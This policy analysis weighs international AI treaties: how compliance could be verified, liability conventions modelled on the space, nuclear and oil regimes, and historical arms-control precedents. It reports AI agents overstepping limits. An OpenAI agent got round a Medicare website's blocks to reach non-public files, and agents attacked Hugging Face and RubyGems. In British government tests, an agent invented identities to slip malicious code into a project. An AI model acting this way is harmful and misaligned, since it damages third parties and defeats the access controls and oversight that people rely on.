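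A developer could log everything its chips did, and inspectors could rerun parts of the log to check the results. Both governments would need to trust the data centre where the rerun took place, which Scher and Thiergart consider very difficult to achieve. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record traffic between a data centre and the outside world without a processor that both sides trust. This gives inspectors raw evidence of how much computing took place, which others would still have to interpret.

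Records can show that declared chips were too busy to have trained a forbidden model, but they can't reveal undeclared chips. A log that counts only training also can't stop a developer from improving a small model by fine-tuning it or training it on a larger model's outputs.

Spies, intercepted messages and whistleblowers can reveal things that sensors would miss, including intentions. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well, and note that other treaties have used them. But small sites have fewer insiders who could talk. A government that learns of a violation through a spy may also hesitate to publish the proof, because that could expose the source.

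The more elegant verification methods are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough, so a programme that started now would be ready between 2032 and 2034. Existing security features on Nvidia's H100 chips do not yet cover computations spread across many chips, such as frontier training. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the methods they studied need years of research, but stress that physical access can often take their place. A treaty in the next few years would therefore have to rely mostly on on-site inspectors.

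### Why inspection itself can put a state off

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom limit arms because inspections can reveal too much. Fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why they so seldom do, because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect. But a deal needs enough transparency to expose cheating without leaving the inspected state weaker than before, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

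The model shows what determines how much inspection is enough. Ignoring the discount for delay, a state keeps a deal without inspectors if (λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S is at least λG − k. Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, τ is the chance that the rival's own intelligence catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, S is the saving from avoiding an arms race, G is the gain from successful cheating, and k is the cost of cheating. For example, suppose λ = 0.2, S = 1 and k = 0.1. If successful cheating would gain the state 2, the rival's intelligence must catch at least one in eight of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If it would gain 4, intelligence must catch at least five in eight.

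The more a state could gain by cheating, the better detection must be, and at some point that means letting inspectors in. An agreement must also keep the inspected state secure, but inspectors who come to check for forbidden weapons may learn how to attack a base, or recruit agents there. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure about Germany. The limits that worked best in that period were on large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage.

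AI seems close to the worst case for a binding agreement, because the prize is large and much of what matters can't be seen from outside. An inspector in an American laboratory might learn how the best model was trained, which is part of what keeps the United States ahead. Commercial data centres may also host military work, and a list of their locations and contents would help anyone planning to attack them. The leader has more secrets to lose, so the same inspection is riskier for it than for a state that is behind.

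The AI counterpart of the warships would be very large data centres, whose construction each government can already watch by satellite without permission. An agreement limited to their construction might be easy to check and hard to cheat on, but it would not cover what goes on inside them.

Engineers hope to escape the trade-off by building chips that can prove what they have done without revealing anything else. Aarne and Petrie discuss a guarantee processor, a small extra chip in a sealed case, that could certify how much computing an AI chip had performed. Each side would worry about a hidden back door in the other's design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor, with the device locking if the two gave different results, or that each bloc could design the sealed case that guards its rival's chips. Inspectors could also take apart one finished device in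 every thousand, which would give them a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged ones. All of this would require the rivals' engineers to cooperate before any treaty exists, and it would add to the cost of every chip.

### Reasons a leader might still sign

The worked example may describe the wrong game. When the chance of catastrophe is above the turning point, neither state wants to race if the other holds back. But if a state expects its rival to race, it would rather race too, because restraint is worthless if the rival wins. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, and Aarne and Petrie use it to describe a stable AI agreement. Promises, simultaneous entry and inspections are valuable in such a game because they let each state act on its existing preference for mutual restraint.

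Laboratory experiments support this view. Barrett describes an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues, in which groups of six players could avoid a 90% chance of losing all their remaining money if together they paid in €120 over ten rounds. The players could not talk, and only half of the ten groups succeeded. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players knew the threshold and could exchange pledges, and 18 of 20 groups succeeded. The incident channel and the dialogue between Washington and Beijing might likewise help the two governments coordinate, but only if both already believe d is above the turning point, and the American government gives no sign that it does.

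Beliefs can change quickly, though. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to nuclear war at one in three or more, and argues that beliefs this strong explain why governments later accepted inspections they would otherwise have found intolerable. In the worked example, a danger of one in three makes racing worth 1.07, slightly more than the agreement, so a leader who held that estimate about AI would need only a small concession to sign.

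An accident might produce such a shift, depending on how people interpret it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the United States continued to reject global governance but agreed to a channel for reporting incidents. A government could take an incident that caused little damage as proof that companies can cope, or it could blame its rival and speed up its own AI development. An accident is most likely to increase support for an agreement if the agreement would clearly have prevented it.

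Changes of government may matter as much. New Books Network's "Jane Vaynman, 'Enemies in Agreement'", a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, reports her argument that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. The model's p, W and d belong to whoever is in charge rather than to the country, so an American president who took office in 2029 could bring different values.

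States also care about things the model leaves out, such as reputation. Finke expects great powers to keep an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations, since nothing else would bind them tightly. Finke also thinks reputation matters more if countries with and without advanced AI continue to profit from trading with each other. In the worked example, with a 20% chance of catastrophe, the leader would sign if it would lose more than 0.28 in trade and goodwill by staying out.

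The threat of trade penalties has changed US policy before. When the United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002, the World Trade Organization ruled against it and allowed the European Union to retaliate. The EU planned to target politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that mattered in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs shortly before the retaliation was due to start. Barrett uses the case to show how a treaty can make a powerful member comply.

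The United States was already a member of the World Trade Organization and benefited from belonging to it, whereas an AI convention would have to create both the benefits and the penalties. Europe could deny American developers its market, and the Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines. But American companies would see such measures as coercion by allies, and the administration has already shown how it responds to foreign rules on American technology companies. Steel tariffs were also a small matter for Washington, worth giving up to save a few votes in Florida. A president who believes that AI decides which country leads the world would not give up the race for a similar electoral gain.

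## Could states agree on liability for harm that AI does across borders?

A liability convention would spare leading AI states the inspections that might expose their secrets. Governments have already written liability conventions for spacecraft, nuclear plants and oil tankers. The United States, China and Russia joined some and stayed out of others, and several more never took effect.

### The Medicare breach

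In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines tried to get data from an Australian government website that publishes totals from Medicare, the national health insurance programme. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent got round the blocks and reached files that were not public, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names. The company found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

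Australia's security agencies did not notice the breach. OpenAI discovered it around 11 August, while reviewing its models' behaviour after the attack on Hugging Face. The company waited until 10 September to report it, by email to a generic government address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach two weeks later and said an inquiry would consider criminal charges, as ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported.

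No charges followed. The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and saw no need for further action, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A conviction would also have been hard to get. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, said that the offence of unauthorised access requires intent or knowledge. An AI agent cannot legally have either, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company did.

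A civil claim does not need proof of a crime, but the government lost little beyond staff time and an ageing website. A larger, private loss shows the difficulties better. Suppose the agent had scrambled a Melbourne clinic's billing records, costing it A$2 million. The clinic is not an OpenAI customer, so no contract determines who pays.

### Suing without a convention

Australian courts can hear a claim against a foreign company over damage suffered in Australia, so the clinic could sue at home. OpenAI could ask the judge to decline the case, but it would have to show that the court was clearly inappropriate. The clinic could instead sue in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, but it would have to pay American lawyers, and the judge might decide that the case should be heard in Australia.

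The court would then have to decide which country's law applied. An Australian judge would use the law of the place where the wrong happened, which is debatable when an AI agent is involved. The records were in Melbourne, but OpenAI could argue that any mistake it made was poor supervision of the agent in California. A Californian judge would weigh the interests of both places. Neither place has a settled rule for AI agents, and courts in both would probably treat the case as negligence.

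To win a negligence claim, the clinic must show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused an injury the law recognises (Keith, 2026, *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*). All of these are open to dispute. Courts in both countries are wary of compensating purely financial losses, and scrambled data may not count as damaged property. There is also little agreement yet on which precautions are reasonable.

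Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes two American law professors on fault. Ryan Calo thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Anat Lior is more optimistic about claimants' chances because courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. An AI agent that bypasses a refusal seems to be a similar case.

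Lior's argument helps only a clinic that knows whose agent caused the harm. In May 2026 the software registry RubyGems paused new signups after an attack involving hundreds of packages. Independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai", according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating. The best evidence in such a case is the company's own logs, but a victim abroad may not know they exist.

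If the clinic won in Melbourne, it would still have to collect the money from OpenAI. It could seize any assets OpenAI has in Australia. Otherwise it would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment, which no treaty between the two countries requires the court to do. California law allows enforcement, but OpenAI could object that the Australian court had no authority over it by American standards. The same law excludes fines and penalties, so it would not cover the "significant penalties" that Australia now wants its planned AI regulator to impose.

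The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, a general treaty on enforcing civil judgments across borders, would not help much. The United States has signed it but not ratified it. For wrongs outside a contract, its main rule covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the harmful act took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. The rule would not cover an Australian judgment against the operator of an AI agent that ran on American servers and scrambled data in Melbourne, because data is not tangible property and the act took place in the United States.

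### Making the state pay

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 avoids these problems by having governments settle claims between themselves. A state that launches a space object must compensate for any damage the object does on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if the state was not at fault. Compensation is not capped, and the victim's government can present the claim through diplomats without the victim having to sue first. If talks fail, either side can call for a commission, but its ruling is binding only if both have agreed that it will be.

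There has been one known claim under the 1972 Space Liability Convention. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed C$6 million. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without accepting liability. Canada waited three years to recover about a fifth of its costs, even though nobody disputed whose satellite it was.

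The United States, Russia and China all belong to the 1972 Space Liability Convention. When it was signed, the United States and the Soviet Union launched nearly all spacecraft, so each gained protection from the other's debris, and neither had to fear being judged by a foreign court. China joined in December 1988, while it was negotiating with the United States to launch American-built satellites. It wanted access to that market, and accepting liability was part of being a credible supplier.

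For AI, the equivalent rule would make the United States pay Australia for the harm OpenAI's agent did. The United States could then try to recover the money from OpenAI. The US government already has a similar arrangement for commercial rocket launches, in which companies must buy insurance against claims by outsiders and the government offers to cover part of any claims above the insured amount.

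Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has rejected that arrangement for AI. In September 2026 he told CNBC that Washington could not absolve the laboratories and "take responsibility" itself (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He was addressing the companies and was not discussing a treaty, but a space-style convention would direct every claim from abroad to the US Treasury first.

It is also harder to say which state "launched" an agent. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that agents took unsanctioned action in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. The British state was running models built by American companies, so the treaty would have to hold one of the two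 countries liable or divide liability between them.

### Making the operator pay

The conventions on nuclear accidents and oil spills mostly hold the reactor's operator or the tanker's owner liable, rather than governments, and victims don't have to prove fault. Victims generally cannot sue the firms that designed the reactor or chartered the ship, so they know whom to sue and those firms are protected from claims. In return for bearing the liability, operators and owners have their liability capped. Insurance is compulsory, and an extra fund provides more compensation if the cap is too low to cover the damage. Oil companies that receive cargoes by sea pay for the oil fund, while member states contribute to the nuclear one.

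Oil-spill and nuclear conventions differ on where a victim can sue. Oil-spill victims sue where the damage happened, and other member states must enforce the judgment, while victims of a nuclear accident normally sue in the country where the plant is. Under the oil rules, the Melbourne clinic could sue at home and collect in California, but under the nuclear rules it would have to sue in the United States. A frontier state would much prefer the nuclear rules, because its own courts would decide the claims.

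| Convention | Who pays | Approximate cap | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space liability, 1972 | Launching state | None | Party | Party | Party |
| Nuclear damage (Vienna), 1963 | Plant operator | Set by each state above a low minimum | No | No | Party |
| Supplementary compensation for nuclear damage, 1997 | Operator, then a fund of member states | $400 million plus the fund | Party | No | No |
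| Oil pollution liability, 1992 | Shipowner | $120 million for the largest ships | No | Party | Party |
| Oil pollution fund, 1992 | Companies that receive oil | $280 million including the owner's share | No | Hong Kong only | Party |

The United States stayed out of the older nuclear conventions partly because American law protects suppliers from liability by a different legal route. It ratified the 1997 convention in 2008. Negotiators had added a clause that let it keep its own system, and American reactor companies wanted the protection when they sold abroad.

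In 1984 diplomats wrote new protocols that raised the limits on liability for oil spills, largely to bring in the United States. In practice, the protocols could not take effect unless it joined. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed its own law with higher limits and left individual states free to demand more. The protocols never took effect, and in 1992 the other countries adopted much the same terms with easier conditions for entry into force.

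Russia and China accepted the shipowners' convention, whose costs fall mainly on owners and insurers. China applies the oil fund only to Hong Kong. China is one of the biggest oil importers, so if the fund had also covered the mainland, Chinese companies would have had to pay large levies for spills in other countries. That was probably reason enough for China to set up its own fund.

### The conventions that never took effect

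In 1993 the Council of Europe opened the Lugano Convention on damage from activities dangerous to the environment. Nine states signed it, but none ratified it, and it needed three ratifications to enter into force. It made operators strictly liable, with no cap, for a long and open-ended list of activities, and it covered harm to nature as well as to people and property. Britain and Germany never signed. Critics found the scope too vague and doubted that companies could insure against the liability. The European Union later adopted its own, more limited directive.

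The 1999 liability protocol to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste needs 20 ratifications to enter into force and has about a dozen, none from a major industrial exporter of waste. Governments objected to its compulsory insurance, which can be hard to buy, and to its complicated rules for passing liability from the exporter to the company that disposes of the waste. A 2003 liability protocol on industrial accidents that pollute rivers and lakes across borders has only one party, Hungary.

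A protocol on liability for damage from genetically modified organisms, also a contested technology, took effect in 2018. It leaves liability caps, insurance and most civil claims to national law, and the United States is not a party.

Reactors and tankers are easy to recognise, and their industries benefit from uniform rules. AI is more like the activities covered by the Lugano Convention, because the same model may summarise letters for one customer and run a factory for another. Drafters could limit an AI convention to agents that access computers without permission. That would cover the Medicare breach and most of the incidents disclosed in 2026, but not a model that gives a doctor bad advice.

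### What national law says now

The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to help people prove fault in AI cases. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, even though the EU's 27 governments are used to legislating together.

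The EU did revise its directive on defective products. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software, including AI, as a product. Victims do not have to prove fault. If the technology is too complex for a victim to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court may presume either. When the maker is outside the EU, its importer or representative there may have to pay, which removes most of the problem of suing across borders.

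The directive would still not have covered the Medicare breach. It compensates individuals, not governments or clinics, for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. It also applies to products that a company has put on the market, whereas the Hugging Face attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI used only internally. Many supporters of a treaty worry about harm from escaped research systems.

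American liability law is mostly state law, and courts are still working out how it applies to AI. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim over a chatbot go forward, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes. The Trump administration has answered demands for regulation by pointing to liability. Bessent told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was to hold creators liable for what they build, and that AI labs were asking for an exemption, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He seems to have had in mind a narrower request from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for a waiver covering certain conversations about safety between companies. However, OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

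Preferring lawsuits to rules works only if the lawsuits can succeed, and experts doubted that American law covers rogue agents, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap:

- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would make developers liable under civil and criminal law if they knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.
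- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported.
- A draft from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027. That is four short of the 60 votes most bills need, so a proposal with Republican support has the best chance.

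The AI LEAD Act, another Senate bill, would bar foreign developers from deploying AI in the United States unless they name an agent there who can receive lawsuits, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. This would help an American hospital sue a Chinese company, but it would not help a Chinese or Australian hospital sue an American company.

China relies mainly on its Civil Code, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault but generally requires fault for other harm. The Hangzhou Internet Court applied the fault rule, which is less favourable to victims, to a chatbot that had given a user wrong information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court treated the chatbot as a service, found the company not at fault, and ruled that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company.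 Chinese courts enforce foreign judgments under a treaty or where they expect the other country to enforce Chinese ones, so a foreign claimant's prospects of enforcing a judgment in China depend on which country's court gave it.

### Is liability easier to agree on than safety limits?

A liability convention would spare frontier states inspections and training limits, and it would fit their current practice. The American government already says that developers should pay for harm their systems cause, and both Chinese and American courts apply ordinary liability law to AI companies. The convention would mostly extend a duty that companies already have at home to harm they cause abroad.

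The industry could gain too. OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, Axios reported, and more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked it to keep documents about the Hugging Face attack. A company in that position would benefit from a single rule on who pays, with one court and a known maximum liability, and from a rule that stops victims from suing everyone in the chain. According to Dickinson Wright, one big AI provider has already rewritten its contracts to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, but such a contract cannot bind an outsider like the clinic.

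Payments would still go mostly from the frontier states to other countries, though the imbalance may be smaller than it looks. Many known targets of OpenAI's agents in 2026 were American, including the Commerce Department, and a convention would not cover those cases. American hospitals may also want protection from Chinese agents one day. But that benefit depends on future accidents, whereas the first claims would probably be against companies such as OpenAI.

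Politics makes the imbalance worse. Washington has called Australian plans to make platforms responsible for their users' safety "censorship", according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). An Australian judgment against OpenAI could meet the same response. China is also wary, because in 2025 a federal judge in Missouri ordered it to pay about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the covid pandemic. China refused to take part in the case and rejects the ruling.

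The hardest problem is the size of the possible loss. Keith reported that some members of a panel in Washington discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, each reactor site carries $500 million of insurance and all the operators promise to contribute after an accident, for a total of about $16 billion. Compensation can far exceed such cover. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the operator paid more than 10 trillion yen, over 80 times the 120 billion yen of cover that Japanese law had required.

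Suppose an AI company has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion a year. If a convention capped its liability at $16 billion, the company would expect to pay $16 million a year and would have little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Removing the cap does not fully solve this, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and no one could collect damages after a harm that ended civilisation. A company worth $100 billion would expect to pay at most $100 million a year, only a tenth of the expected damage.

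Drafters would therefore face objections whether or not they capped liability. Unlimited liability helped to sink the Lugano Convention, and insurers and companies are unlikely to accept it. But a cap would give companies partial immunity, and Bessent has based the administration's position on refusing immunity. Hawley would probably call a cap a gift to the industry.

A convention could cap liability only for companies that let independent auditors test their models, and leave all others with unlimited liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes similar proposals that give developers immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. The audit requirement would reintroduce a form of inspection, but a company could choose an auditor from its own country, which is easier to accept than a visit from a rival state's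 officials.

Strict liability also gives companies more reason to study the dangers of their models. *We should push for no-fault liability* argues that when companies are liable only for negligence, this research creates evidence against them. If they must pay for harm regardless of fault, they have a strong reason to investigate. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a company might still prefer not to discover harm that the victim hasn't noticed.

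For that reason, a duty to tell victims matters more at first than any formula for compensation, and it is much easier to agree on. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome laws requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The incident channel planned by Washington and Beijing would carry warnings only between the two governments, so it would not alert a victim such as a clinic in Melbourne.

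## When have leading powers signed treaties that limit a technology they lead in?

A liability convention would make a leading state's companies pay for accidents. A treaty that limits the technology itself is a bigger concession. Since 1945, the leading powers have often had to decide whether to join such treaties, and they joined four of the ten listed here. Those four either mainly limited other countries or required the leaders to give up things they could already do without.

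| Proposal or treaty | Leading states | What they gave up, or would have | What they gained, or would have | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | Its few atomic bombs, once controls worked | No Soviet bomb | The Soviet Union refused |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | United States, Soviet Union | Bombs in orbit, claims to the Moon | The same restraint from the rival | Both joined |
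| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Handing nuclear weapons to allies | Fewer nuclear rivals | All joined |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Germ weapons | Fewer states with a cheap weapon of mass destruction | Both joined; Moscow cheated |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | United States, Soviet Union | A free hand with lunar resources | A share in a common system | Neither joined |
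| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | United States | Chemicals that destroy ozone | The ozone layer, and a market for substitutes | Joined |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | United States, Russia | Nuclear test explosions | A brake on rivals' new warheads | US never ratified; Russia withdrew its ratification |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | United States, Russia, China | Anti-personnel mines | Fewer civilian casualties | None joined |
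| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | United States, as largest emitter | Cheap fossil energy | Slower warming | US never ratified |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | The nine nuclear-armed states | Their whole arsenals | An end to nuclear danger, if all complied | None joined |

### Weapons the leaders could spare

By 1967 the two superpowers could deliver nuclear warheads more reliably by missile than from orbit, so they lost little by promising in the Outer Space Treaty not to station them in space. The treaty does not ban military satellites or missiles that only pass through space. Its ban on claiming territory there was useful to both, because neither could be sure of reaching the Moon first. The US Senate approved the treaty 88 to 0.

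President Richard Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in November 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The United States already had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer states to acquire a cheap alternative. The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on inspections, partly to protect the secrets of its companies and its biodefence work.

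The Soviet deception did limited harm to the United States because the Americans had no use for the weapons they had given up. A secret breach of a limit on AI training could cause the party that complied to lose the AI race.

### Refusals

In the Baruch Plan of June 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, from the mines onward. No state could have used a veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan also asked the Soviet Union to stop its own programme while the Americans kept their knowledge, and the Soviets expected the United States to dominate the authority. The Soviet Union continued its programme and tested a bomb three years later.

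A country that is behind in a technology does not always sign a treaty to limit it. Stalin was far behind in nuclear weapons, but he refused because he expected to catch up and did not trust the body that would enforce the agreement. China might see an American proposal on AI in the same way.

The Moon Agreement, the landmine ban and the nuclear weapons ban had strong support from states with little to give up. The Moon Agreement calls lunar resources the "common heritage of mankind" and provides for a future international system to share them. Fewer than 20 states belong, and none has landed people on the Moon. Over 160 states joined the landmine ban, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave because they feared Russia. A UN conference adopted the nuclear weapons ban by 122 votes to one, with the nuclear-armed states absent.

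Under the Kyoto Protocol, the United States would have had to cut greenhouse gas emissions while China and India had no targets. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such arrangement months before diplomats finished the text. President Bill Clinton signed the protocol anyway but never submitted it to the Senate for ratification.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets the leading nuclear powers keep their weapons and obliges nearly all other states never to acquire any. The leading powers are defined as those that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). The other members must also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament.

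In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the superpowers gave up the option of transferring nuclear weapons to other countries. Each had earlier adopted its own policy of not giving nuclear weapons to states that had none, according to Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025). Those policies had weakened by about 1960. Moscow had promised to help China get the bomb, and Washington planned a NATO fleet with mixed crews and nuclear missiles, which would have given West Germany a role. The Soviet Union insisted that the United States drop the fleet. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson accepted wording that barred the transfer of control over nuclear weapons to anyone, according to the Wilson Center's *If one tightens the screw to the limit*. American weapons could stay in Europe under American control.

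The two rivals then wrote the core of the treaty together, and their agreed draft of August 1967 contained neither inspections nor an article on disarmament. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), those were added later, through bargaining with allies and non-aligned states such as Mexico. The two leaders therefore settled their own terms before the wider negotiation added other states' demands. In the usual UN process, a broad group drafts a text first and then tries to interest the powers.

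Other states objected to the inequality. Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, told Soviet officials in 1967 that the draft would "put a wolf in charge of guarding the sheep". Italian officials complained of "second-class status", and Brazil considered the treaty an affront to its sovereignty. India refused to join and called the treaty discriminatory, but *NPT@50*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA, concludes from archives that India mostly wanted to keep its options open after China's nuclear tests. Pakistan then refused because India had. China denounced the treaty as superpower domination, but joined in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

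In the mid-1960s, American intelligence thought as many as 15 more countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons. Only five built them after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and one of those, South Africa, later gave its weapons up. How much the treaty explains this is disputed. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Etel Solingen, who credits the treaty with some successes but thinks governments' domestic interests may have mattered more.

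The leading nuclear powers have done less to keep their side of the bargain. Russia and the United States still hold about 90% of the world's nuclear warheads, and the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The conference that reviewed the NPT that spring was the third in a row to end without agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, identifies Iran as the immediate cause, but Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, also finds divisions over disarmament and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The NPT remains in force, and almost every state still belongs to it.

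### The Montreal Protocol

The United States was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1980s, and the American company DuPont made more than any other firm. CFCs were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, but they destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. The US Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to none.

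The Montreal Protocol's benefits to the United States were unusually large relative to its costs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated long-run benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, against costs of about $21 billion. The United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had cut its CFCs, so it had no reason to race.

Substitutes for CFCs were not yet ready when states signed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, an American company, had said it could develop them in a few years if regulation created a market, and the protocol created one worldwide. DuPont had less to fear from foreign competitors under the protocol because they faced the same limits.

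Drafters also had to stop production from moving to countries outside the protocol. They barred members from buying CFCs from non-members and later from selling to them, and extended the import ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member closed another market to outsiders, which made staying out more expensive.

Trade measures alone did not bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol, because both were planning to give hundreds of millions of people refrigerators. Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply, but the two governments also wanted money. In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to a fund that would pay for the switch to other chemicals. China joined the treaty the next year and India the year after. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, a small sum compared with the treaty's benefits. Every UN member has now joined.

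The protocol's members could also expand it, and in 2016 they agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate (Du Toit, 2023, *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*).

Cheating was possible, but it could be detected without entering factories. In the 2010s, monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan picked up new emissions of a banned CFC, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the findings were published.

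### Clauses that name states

Some treaties take effect only after particular states ratify them, so that no leader has to restrain itself alone. These conditions have had very different results. The NPT needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states, and took effect within 20 months. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from states that together used at least two thirds of the world's controlled chemicals, so in practice the big users had to ratify. It took effect in just over a year.

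The test ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states with nuclear reactors or research programmes have all ratified it. India, which was listed against its will, refused to sign. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Thirty years after its adoption, the treaty is still not in force, although its monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

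A treaty's rule for taking effect can shift power to a minor party, as the Kyoto Protocol's did. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by industrial countries that had produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, which had produced 36%, refused to ratify, the others could not reach 55% without Russia, which had produced 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

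An AI convention could use a share of compute in the same way, but the threshold would have to be very high. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, so any threshold from two-thirds to 90% would require the United States to join but not China. A threshold above 90% would require China, but also many smaller states, any of which might bargain as Russia did. It would be simpler for the convention to name the two frontier states as required ratifiers.

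### The newest test: cybercrime

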